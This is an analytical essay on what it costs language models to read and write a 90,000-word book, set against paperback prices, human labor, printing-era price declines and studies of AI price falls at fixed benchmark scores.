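|---|---|---|
| Earlier chapters, sent as input | $9.12 | $1.55 |
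| New chapters | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| **Total** | **$13.92** | **$6.35** |

The cached figure assumes that the writer asks for each new chapter before the stored text expires. A writer who spends an afternoon editing between chapters would pay closer to the figure on the left, unless the software stored the text for longer.

Reasoning could add more than either of these. In the small bill, the model generated four reasoning tokens for every answer token. At that ratio, the output for a whole book would cost $24 instead of $4.80. A higher effort setting can add far more. Willison's pelican drawing cost 0.09 cents with Haiku 5.5 at low effort and 3.38 cents at maximum effort. The second drawing took 67,647 output tokens and cost nearly three times as much as having Luna read the book.

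Rewriting the whole book costs $5.76 on Astra without reasoning, because the model has to read the old draft and generate a new one. A first draft and nine complete rewrites would cost $56.64 on Astra and 71 cents on Luna.

Haiku is a poor choice for this job, although its advertised rates match Luna's. Anthropic charges the higher rate for both input and output when the whole draft is in the prompt, and the new draft is too long for one ordinary answer. Anthropic's half-price batch service allows answers of up to 300,000 tokens in a trial version. One rewrite there would cost about 23 cents, compared with seven cents at Luna's standard rate. Working chapter by chapter with short prompts would avoid the surcharge, but each prompt would contain only part of the book.

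### Paying for speed

All of these figures use standard rates. OpenAI's November price list gives these costs for the book on Astra at each speed of service:

| Service | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $0.48 | $2.40 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $0.58 | $2.88 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $0.67 | $3.36 |
| Standard | $0.96 | $4.80 |
| Fast | $1.92 | $9.60 |
| Ultrafast | $2.88 | $14.40 |

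OpenAI plans to double the Ultrafast rates on 1 March 2027, which would raise the cost of writing the book to $28.80. It also charges 10% more to customers who require their data to be processed in a particular region. Waiting for the batch service saves little on a single book, but it would save a publisher with 10,000 old titles to summarize $4,800 on input.

### The same book at older prices

The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, originally cost $60 per million tokens for both input and output, so a book of 120,000 tokens cost $7.20 to read or to write. GPT-4 launched in 2023 at $30 per million tokens for input and $60 for output, which made the same book $3.60 to read and $7.20 to write.

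| Model | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | $7.20 | $7.20 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $3.60 | $7.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | $1.80 | $9.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | $0.96 | $4.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | $0.012 | $0.06 |

The first three rows are hypothetical because those models could not process a whole book at once. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens at a time, including its answer, and the standard GPT-4 about 8,000, so a customer had to split the book into pieces. With GPT-3, each request might have held 1,500 tokens of the book, 100 of instructions and a 400-token summary. Eighty such requests would have covered the book for $9.60. They would have produced 80 separate summaries, too long in total for GPT-3 to combine in a single request, and no request would have included both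 the opening and the ending of the book.

How much the price has fallen depends on which models one compares. Reading the book costs 1/600 as much with Luna as with GPT-3, and writing it costs 1/120 as much. From GPT-4 to Astra, each OpenAI's best model in its day, the cost of reading fell by nearly three quarters and the cost of writing by a third. GPT-4 had no separate reasoning to pay for, so the saving on writing disappears if Astra generates more than one reasoning token for every two tokens of the book.

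In *Doing Business with Chatbots*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar estimate for an hour of reading when GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 per million tokens. He assumed that a person reads 250 words a minute and that the prompts are as long as the answers. An hour's worth of text then takes 20,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, which cost eight cents with GPT-3.5 Turbo and $1.80 with GPT-4. At current rates, the same hour would cost 1.2 cents with Luna and 96 cents with Astra, again without reasoning.

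### Beside the price of a paperback

The comparison with ordinary purchases assumes American prices of $18 for a new paperback, $12 for an e-book and $5 for a coffee. These are round figures, not averages. The $20 subscription is Anthropic's Pro plan, and the $15 wage is Ng's figure for the hourly minimum in some parts of the United States. The table shows how many times each amount would pay for the book, rounded down.

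| Purchase | Price | Readings by Luna | Readings by Astra | Books written by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | $5 | 416 | 5 | 1 |
| E-book | $12 | 1,000 | 12 | 2 |
| An hour's work at minimum wage | $15 | 1,250 | 15 | 3 |
| Paperback | $18 | 1,500 | 18 | 3 |
| A month of a chatbot subscription | $20 | 1,666 | 20 | 4 |

On these assumptions, reading a book is cheap with any of OpenAI's current models. Writing one with Astra costs about as much as the coffee if the model finishes in one attempt without reasoning. If it used four reasoning tokens for each token of text, the book would cost more to write than the paperback costs to buy.

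The reading figures exclude the price of the book. Someone who pays $12 for an e-book and has Luna read it spends $12.012, assuming the license and file format allow it. A person reading at Ng's 250 words a minute would need six hours to finish the same book. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $90, five times the price of the paperback.

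## What the comparison with the price of a book shows

Luna can read a 90,000-word book for 1.2 cents, while a new paperback costs about $18. It is easy to conclude that AI text is now far cheaper than books. The argument runs:

1. Having a model process a book-length text costs less than buying a copy of a book.
2. The processing and the copy are comparable goods.
3. So text from an AI model is cheaper than books.

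Processing a book's text with a language model is usually cheaper than buying the book, but the two prices cover different things. The goods are not comparable for anyone who wants to read the book, and they are only partly comparable for someone who wants a few facts from it.

### One more use and a retail price

Processing a book isn't always cheaper than buying one. Having Astra write a book can cost more than the paperback if the model reasons at length, and many books are free to read because a library lends them or their copyright has expired.

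A bigger difficulty is that a token price is a charge for one more use of a model that already exists. The price of a paperback also has to pay for writing, editing, printing, shipping and selling. Some of these costs arise once per title and the others once per copy:

cost per copy = one-time costs ÷ copies sold + cost of making and selling each copy

Suppose a publisher spends $40,000 on editing, design and marketing, and $12 a copy on printing, shipping, royalties and the bookseller's share. If the book sells 2,000 copies, each one costs $32. At 10,000 copies the cost per copy is $16, and at 100,000 it is $12.40. On these invented figures, an $18 book loses money with 2,000 buyers and earns a good profit with 100,000.

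An e-book needs no paper or shipping, so sending one more copy costs the seller well under a cent. Having Luna read the book costs more than that, so the book is cheaper when an extra copy is compared with an extra reading.

Customers pay the price, so a defender of the argument could fairly reply that the difference between $12 and one cent matters to their budgets. But that difference doesn't show which kind of text costs less to produce.

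Token prices also have to cover training, much as book prices have to cover editing. If training cost $1 billion and customers used a quadrillion tokens over the model's life, each million tokens would have to contribute $1. Luna's blended price of $0.20 per million tokens could not cover that even if the chips were free, so a small model must cost much less to train or be used far more. A developer can spread the cost of training over all customers' requests, whatever text they involve, while a publisher can recover the cost of editing a novel only from people who want that novel.

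### Reading a book and having it read

The owner of a printed book can read it repeatedly, lend it or sell it. Someone who pays to run a model on a book gets only the output they asked for, such as a summary, and usually has to buy the book as well.

A model's reading of a novel doesn't replace the customer's own, because the buyer is paying for the six hours of reading. But a builder who only needs the minimum width of a staircase would gladly skip six hours of reading a building code. In that case, model inference does compete with the book, since the builder might otherwise have bought a copy and searched it.

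They also compete when a book is so famous that a model can discuss it without receiving the text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced from the full text and from memory. The summaries based on the text were usually better, but for some books, including *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, those from memory did better in many of the tests. A student who wants a summary of *Ulysses* may therefore do just as well without buying the novel or paying to send its text to a model, though this is unlikely to work for an obscure book.

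### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

A model can store a book's contents only if its training data included the book or writing about it, so the developer needs lawful access to that text. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over its use of their work. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that AI companies could train on legally purchased books, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). But he found that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

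The settlement covers 482,460 works, and authors or publishers claimed 440,490 of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that leaves $3,127 for each claimed work after legal fees and other costs. If the publisher still holds the rights, the author normally gets half. Several parties filed appeals in August, which could delay the payments.

Buying an $18 paperback of each work on the list would have cost Anthropic about $8.7 million. The settlement was more than 170 times as much, but the $3,127 per work does not measure a book's value to an AI company. The judge compared the payment with $750, the minimum that copyright law sets for each infringed work, and weighed it against the risks of a trial. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement.

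The payment also doesn't give Anthropic a license. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their books up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over text its models generate and over anything the company does later. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it told the court it had not used them to train any model it released commercially.

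Nobody was paid for many of the pirated files. Publishers Weekly explains, in *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*, that some were duplicates or weren't books, and that many titles lacked the required registration with the US Copyright Office.

The case concerned copies that a developer made. A customer who sends a copyrighted e-book to a model also needs lawful access to the book, which usually means paying for it.

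### How accurately models read whole books

If a model's answer is wrong, it hardly matters that it cost only a cent. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of the book priced here. The paper excluded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the text, so that memory of the novels would be little help.

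They compared three ways of giving a model the text. In the cheapest, software found the three short passages most similar to the question and sent only those. Another let the model search the book up to eight times. The most expensive was to send the whole novel. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the models answered correctly:

| Text supplied | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
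|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages | 48.8 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| Up to eight searches | 50.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Whole novel | 49.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |

With only three passages, the small model did almost as well as the large ones. The large ones improved greatly when given the whole novel, but the small one barely changed. At Astra's current rates, three such passages cost 1.2 cents to send and a 250,000-token novel costs $2. A customer may need to pay for both the longer input and the better model to get a reliable answer.

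These models date from 2025, and current ones probably score higher. A perfect score isn't quite possible, since the researchers checked 100 questions and found only 95 fully correct.

A strong model can outperform people on some kinds of close reading. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) gave models a whole book and a passage of literary criticism with a quotation from the book removed, then asked them to supply the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for human experts and 29.1% for the best open-weight model.

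Someone with a suitable computer can also get answers for free. *MeReader* (2026), which describes an offline reading assistant, tested ten small models on 30 questions each, using passages retrieved from books. Two of the best scored about 0.75 out of 1 and took around 30 seconds per answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers, so the score measures agreement with a larger model rather than with a human reader.

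Summaries are harder to check than short answers. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can identify summaries that contain false statements, such as a wrong name, a reversed cause or an invented event. The summarized passages come from novels and are about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. The paper describes the test as challenging for current models. It tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

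The test suggests that a customer can't simply pay for a second model to catch the first model's mistakes, though it doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries contain mistakes. A person who checks a summary against the whole book spends the six hours that the summary was supposed to save.

### A long text and a publishable book

Astra can generate 90,000 words for $4.80, but a publisher might not want them. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) applies a set of storytelling rules to the first chapters that models write. A language model extracts details such as the characters' goals and the unanswered questions, and an ordinary program then checks them against the rules. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

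| Check on the first chapter | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | The researchers' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of view stays consistent | 86.9 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| Opening situation is clear | 78.6 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| A character responds to a blocked goal | 25.3 | 51.4 | 74.0 |
| A mystery remains open | 7.2 | 6.4 | 32.3 |
| Explanations come when the story needs them | 4.2 | 3.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 usually wrote clear openings, but they seldom left the reader with a mystery or held back an explanation until the story needed it. A good novel can lack any of these qualities, and the researchers designed both the test and one of the models in it. The scores are therefore better evidence of particular weaknesses than of how far a model is from writing a publishable novel. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

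A writer could try to solve the problem by generating many drafts. Ten from Astra would cost $48 without reasoning. Reading all ten to choose the best would take a person 60 hours, worth $900 at $15 an hour. The publisher in the earlier example would still have to spend $40,000 on editing, design and marketing, unless a model could do some of that work.

### Models and people who work on text

Models compete more directly with people who summarize, proofread, translate or ghostwrite than with books. The next table gives the minimum cost for a person to do each job on a 90,000-word book, assuming the person earns $15 an hour, reads 250 words a minute and types 40 words a minute without stopping to think. The last column assumes four reasoning tokens for each token of output.

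| Job | Minimum time | Labor at $15 an hour | Astra, no reasoning | Astra, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-word summary | 6.2 hours | $93 | $0.99 | $1.09 |
| Proofreading | 6 hours | $90 | $5.76 | $24.96 |
| Translation | 37.5 hours | $563 | $5.76 | $24.96 |
| Ghostwriting | 37.5 hours | $563 | $4.80 | $24.00 |

The proofreading figures are based on Astra returning the entire corrected text. A list of corrections would cost less. The translation figures are based on the assumption that the translation needs as many tokens as the original.

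Professionals work more slowly than this and charge more than the minimum wage, so the real gap is wider. Even at one cent a word, a translator would earn $900 for the book, 36 times the cost of using Astra with reasoning.

A person also provides things the table leaves out, such as responsibility for mistakes and knowledge of what the client wants. A client who doesn't trust the model's translation might hire a bilingual editor to compare it with the original. Reading both texts takes at least 12 hours, which costs $180 at the same wage. The total is then about $205, and tokens are an eighth of that. This is still much less than $563, provided the editor doesn't have to rewrite much.

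The argument about cheap text works better here than with books, because the customer wants the same result from the model as from the person and would supply the manuscript in either case. The quality of the model's result and the amount of checking it needs remain uncertain.

### How printing changed the price of books

Printing replaced much of the work of copying text by hand. Our World in Data, a statistics site, reproduces an estimate by the economic historian Gregory Clark that a medieval copyist could write about 3,000 words a day. At that speed, a 90,000-word book took about 30 days to copy.

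In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence printed 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues* for three times what a scribe would have charged for one. Each printed copy therefore cost about 1/340 as much as a handwritten one. Most of the saving depended on finding enough buyers, because a printer who sold only three copies would have had to charge as much as the scribe to cover the cost.

Book prices fell steadily. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) estimates that they fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. On the LSE's business blog, Dittmar and Seabold estimate that prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century, or by 1.7% a year after adjusting for differences in content and features such as illustrations. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* cites a roughly fivefold fall in the Netherlands. Clark found that English book prices fell 20-fold over two centuries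 relative to the wages of building craftsmen.

| Estimate | Period | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dittmar, Europe | 1450–1500 | 67% | 2.2% |
| Dittmar and Seabold, Europe | First 100 years of printing | 91% | 2.4% |
| The same, adjusted for content and features | First 100 years of printing | 82% | 1.7% |
| Netherlands | 1460–1550 | 80% | 1.8% |
| Clark, England, relative to wages | First 200 years of printing | 95% | 1.5% |

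The estimates are fairly close, given how much the methods differ. The evidence is weakest for prices before printing. AI Impacts notes that Clark found only 32 English price quotes from before 1450, for manuscripts of varying size and quality.

Competition lowered book prices, as did the printing press itself. Dittmar and Seabold found that when another printing firm entered a city's market, book prices there fell by 25%. Distance protected many local printers from rivals. Dittmar notes that shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

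For people on ordinary wages, the change was large but slow. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019), summarizing Dittmar and Seabold's data, reports that the price of 200 pages fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's. Even so, Bibliopolis, a history of the Dutch book, says books were still not cheap in the sixteenth century. Clark (2004), in *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous*, found that the real wages of the poorest English workers hardly rose between 1280 and 1800, so they had to wait for books to get cheaper.

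### Who read the cheaper books

People bought many more books after printing began. Western Europe produced about three million in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) concludes that lower prices and higher literacy probably caused the increase.

According to Our World in Data, Buringh and Van Zanden calculated literacy from the number of books people bought and the price of those books, assuming that a 1% lower price led people to buy about 1.4% more. Using their estimates to show that cheap books created more readers would therefore be circular.

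Other evidence suggests that literacy rose slowly. Fewer than 10% of Europeans could read and write in 1500, according to a figure from the economic historian Robert Allen, quoted by Hicks in *Literacy Rates in Early Modernity*. In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, about two-thirds of men and 90% of women were still illiterate, Hill reports in *Counting signatures*, a review of a book by the historian David Cressy. Literacy also had setbacks, including one between 1580 and 1610. Hill suggests that Bible reading may explain the first rapid growth, and that economic conditions probably explain most of the later rises and falls.

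The English figures probably understate the number of readers, because historians usually count people who could sign their names. Schools taught reading before writing, so a child who left early might be able to read but not sign. Hailwood (2023) adds in *The Rabble that Can Write* that people who didn't sign in full left many other marks, from initials to drawings of tools, and these may reflect different levels of skill.

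According to Dittmar, the early buyers were mostly merchants, lawyers, officials and other members of the urban middle class. Cheap texts were necessary for literacy to spread further, but people also needed schools and a reason to learn. Dittmar gives the example of Thomas Platter, who began formal schooling at 18, worked as a rope maker to pay for books and eventually became a professor and printer.

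Dittmar also found that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without them. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up the first press, to argue that printing caused the growth. The economic historian Qiyi Zhao has since found that such distance measures often produce falsely significant results. The city comparison may still be right, but the evidence from distance supports it less than it seemed to.

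Cheap books could also reach nearly every household without transforming the economy. *Economically relevant human capital or multi-purpose consumption good* (Ogilvie, Edwards and Küpker, 2022) studied the possessions of more than 5,000 people in a small town and a village in Württemberg, Germany, between 1610 and 1900. Book ownership was very high from early on, and the state made school compulsory in 1649, yet the area remained poor. Most of the books were religious, and the pattern of ownership didn't suggest that people used them to learn economically useful skills. The result may not apply to large trading cities, where merchants bought manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping.

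Zhao, in *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450–1550*, questions whether the price of a medieval book is the right thing to measure. Printing encouraged firms to produce shorter, simpler books for poorer and less educated readers. Such books would have been unprofitable as manuscripts, so they have no earlier price to compare with. Language models similarly produce new kinds of text, such as a 300-word answer to one tenant's question about a lease. No publisher could have printed that answer at a profit, and it has no obvious counterpart in a bookshop.

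## The price of a fixed level of performance

Analysts track language model prices over time using the price at constant capability, which is the lowest price at each date for a fixed level of performance. They use this measure because a model released today had no price last year, and many of last year's models are no longer sold.

Economists had the same difficulty with lighting. Candles, oil lamps and electric bulbs are different products, so the history of candle prices shows little about how the cost of light changed. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus priced the light itself. He worked out what each technology cost per lumen-hour, which is one lumen of light for one hour. A candle gives off roughly a dozen lumens.

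Two modern bulbs show why this helps. A filament bulb uses about 60 watts to give 800 lumens, and an LED bulb uses about 9. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 1,000 lumen-hours costs 1.1 cents with the filament bulb and 0.17 cents with the LED. The price of electricity is the same in both cases and the LED bulb may cost more to buy, but running it costs less than a sixth as much for the same amount of light.

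Customers pay for tokens to get answers, much as they pay for electricity to get light. A newer model may need fewer tokens, or cheaper ones, to get the same number of answers right.

### The threshold method

The usual measure of performance is a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. An analyst chooses a score on it and then calculates:

price at constant capability = lowest price among the models on sale that reach the score

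The price falls in steps, dropping each time a cheaper model reaches the score and staying flat in between. There is no price before the first model reaches the score, so the method can't measure the change from impossible to expensive.

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller 2024), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracks the lowest price of a fixed score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model with that score was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small Meta model, at $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year.

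A score of 42% isn't much on a test where guessing gets 25%. Appenzeller also tracked the price of scoring 83%, which GPT-4 was the first model to reach, in March 2023. That price fell by a factor of 62 in about 20 months, or roughly 12 per year. The best models didn't get cheaper in the same way. Appenzeller points out that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its leading model in late 2024, the same price as GPT-3 at launch.

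Appenzeller searched only a few companies' models. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, covered more models and six benchmarks. Each performance threshold was the score of a well-known model. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the threshold, and the fastest falls were the most recent.

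Their best-known result concerns GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it. The blended price of that score fell in these steps:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
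| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the price fell 40-fold a year, based on a trend line through the prices in the table. The prices themselves fell 313-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Most of the drop came between February and May 2024, and the price fell by only a cent in the next seven months.

The test has four options per question, so GPT-4's 33% was only eight percentage points better than guessing. "PhD-level" describes the questions, and a model at this threshold gets two thirds of them wrong.

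In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis and estimated a slower fall in price, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

### Counting questions instead of tokens

Price per million tokens was a reasonable proxy for the price of an answer while models gave answers of similar length, but reasoning models changed that. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task and found that in 32% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more in total. On the same question, one model could use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another.

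The amount of reasoning a model does also changes its score. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), by the software firm CatalystNeuro, gives GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on the Artificial Analysis index as 33.9 at low effort, 47.0 at high effort and 50.1 at the next setting up. The price per token was the same at all three settings. A study of reasoning models therefore has to treat each effort setting as a separate product with its own score and cost per question.

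*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), also from Epoch AI, is the largest study of this kind. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, with detailed data from 2023 onward. For each score and date, it finds the model that reaches the score at the lowest average cost per question.

On average, that cost fell by 47% a quarter. If 53% of the price is left after one quarter, then 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 8%, is left after four, which makes the fall 13-fold a year. In the same way, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the study, break the average down:

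| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows show how much the rate of decline depends on how long ago a level of performance was first reached. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for something no other model can do, until competitors catch up. If the decline slows steadily from the faster of those two rates to the slower, the price of a new level of performance falls by a factor of about 350 in the first two years. After that, it falls much more slowly.

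The decline isn't smooth either. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed from 2025 until mid-2026, when they dropped sharply.

Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence supports a similar rate back to November 2021, when GPT-3 became generally available. They caution against treating the figures as exact.

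### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman and Bye use the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. The test has 198 questions, so the cost of a full run fell from about $59 to eight cents.

Roodman and Bye start with a model they identify as OpenAI's o3, and they give its release date as January 31, 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) also calls it o3 in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. But OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, on that day and did not release o3 itself until April.

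The date and score suggest the model was o3-mini, since o3 scored above 80%, but the cost of 30 cents per question fits o3 better. At o3's launch price of $40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys 7,500 tokens, a plausible amount of reasoning for a hard science question. At o3-mini's price of $4.40, the same amount buys 68,000. Emberson and Roodman's figure may come from a setting that made o3-mini reason at great length. If o3-mini needed only 7,500 tokens, each question cost about three cents, and the fall to Luna's price was about 80-fold.

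The size of the fall also depends on the end date. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, as Willison reported that day. That is one day short of 18 months after January 31, 2025, so the $0.0004 probably reflects the new price. If so, the same question cost about $0.002 the day before, which means the price had fallen 145-fold before the cut reduced it by a further factor of five.

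After the cut, Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. At that rate, $0.0004 buys at most 333 output tokens. Luna therefore answered with very little reasoning, and the saving came from shorter answers as well as cheaper tokens. If the starting model was o3 using 7,500 tokens per question, Luna used about 1/23 as many tokens, at 1/33 of the price per token.

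This level of performance became between 80 and 725 times cheaper in about a year and a half, depending on how one settles these points. Even the lowest figure is more than 18-fold a year, so the price fell faster than the study's average whichever model came first.

### Faster than batteries, DNA sequencing and electricity

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. They seem to be comparing how long each price takes to halve. TechSpot reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, an average fall of 13% a year. At that rate their price halves every five years. The price of AI halves in a little over three months, about an 18th of the time.

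On that reading, the other multiples imply these rates:

| Technology | Period | Average fall per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 92% | 3.3 months |
| DNA sequencing | More than two decades | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 35% | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity | A century, to 1973 | 5% | 15 years |

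Books after the invention of printing would come near the bottom of this table. Dittmar estimated that their price fell by two-thirds in 50 years. At the AI rate, the same fall takes about five months.

The AI figure covers only about three years, though, while the others are averages over decades that include both fast and slow years. The AI record is too short to include a slow decade. Over three years, a 13-fold annual fall makes something about 2,000 times cheaper. Computing became hundreds of billions of times cheaper over 60 years. The price of AI would have to keep falling at its present rate for about seven more years to match that.

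The comparison can be partly adjusted for age. Two years after a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score is falling 4.7-fold a year. On the same measure of speed, this is about 2.4 times as fast as the long-run average for DNA sequencing and 11 times as fast as the average for batteries, which are smaller leads than before the adjustment.

The units are harder to reconcile because language model performance has no natural unit. Engineers price electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* prices sequencing by the base, one letter of the genetic code. Physical quantities like these can be added, just as two lamps give twice as much light as one, but two models that each score 40% on an exam do not add up to a model that scores 80%. The measured rate of price decline therefore depends on the test. Emberson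 and Roodman's results range from 7-fold a year for some game puzzles to 19-fold for some mathematics.

The price of a fixed score also reflects improvements that the price of a physical unit leaves out. The price of computing is usually the price of a given number of calculations. Chess programs have improved as well as chips, so the price of playing chess at grandmaster strength must have fallen faster than the price of a calculation. The price of electricity likewise leaves out improvements in the devices that use it, as the two light bulbs show. It would be fairer to compare the price of an AI answer with the price of light or of a chess move, and the gap between their rates of decline would probably be smaller. The price of a kilowatt-hour would be better compared with the price of a token.

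Nils Lehr raises another difference in a comment under Roodman and Bye's summary. Investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so some of the fall in price may come from subsidies instead of lower costs. Lehr expects that including the companies' losses would make the curve flatter, though nobody in the discussion estimates by how much.

The comparison covers only four technologies, though the summary's title claims a record over "any other transformative technology". A check against all the technologies in Our World in Data's *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2025), which draws mostly on the Santa Fe Institute's database of cost histories, would be stronger evidence. In Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI has clearly fallen fastest, but the exact multiples don't mean much.

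### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark questions spread online, so a model may have seen them, with the answers, during training, a problem researchers call contamination. If recent small models have seen more of the questions than older large ones, contamination makes the price of a given level of performance look lower than it is.

Suppose a new model can solve 65% of the questions on a test and reproduces the answers to another 10% from its training data. It scores 75% and sets a new low price for that score. On new questions of the same difficulty, it will get only 65% right, so a customer who needs 75% must still pay for the more expensive model.

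Appenzeller acknowledges that developers can train a model on MMLU, by accident or on purpose. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Zhu measured the effect of contamination on a price index that adjusts for quality by a different method. Dropping the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the estimated distances between models, which the index depends on, and so changed the index's yearly movement by a factor of about 1.6. If contamination exaggerated Emberson and Roodman's rate by the same factor, the true fall would be about 8-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

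The results by subject may hint at the problem. Prices fell most slowly on game puzzles, and it is easy to make up chess positions that no model has seen. But AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics because it is useful and easy to mark, which would also explain why prices fell faster there.

Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Luna costs a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 did, and customers would quickly notice if it were worse than GPT-4 on their own work.

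### Six questions' difference

Analysts usually choose a threshold after seeing which models exist, and a small change in it can have a large effect. Cottier and colleagues' data include two thresholds on GPQA Diamond that are three percentage points apart, or about six questions. One is GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50% and the other is GPT-4o's score of 53%. Epoch AI's table of prices gives the start and end of each series:

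| | 50% threshold | 53% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First model | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| First price per million tokens | $15.00 | $7.50 |
| Last model | Phi 4, December 2024 | Phi 4, December 2024 |
| Last price per million tokens | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Total fall | 125-fold | 63-fold |
| Trend, per year | About 47-fold | Nearly 900-fold |

The price at 53% fell by half as much in total, but over seven months instead of 13, and the trend line converts that to a far higher annual rate. The study's upper figure of 900 evidently comes from this rate, though no price in the data fell 900-fold in a year.

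The final price for nine of the study's 21 thresholds comes from one small Microsoft model, Phi 4. If Phi 4 did better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, all nine rates of price decline would be too high.

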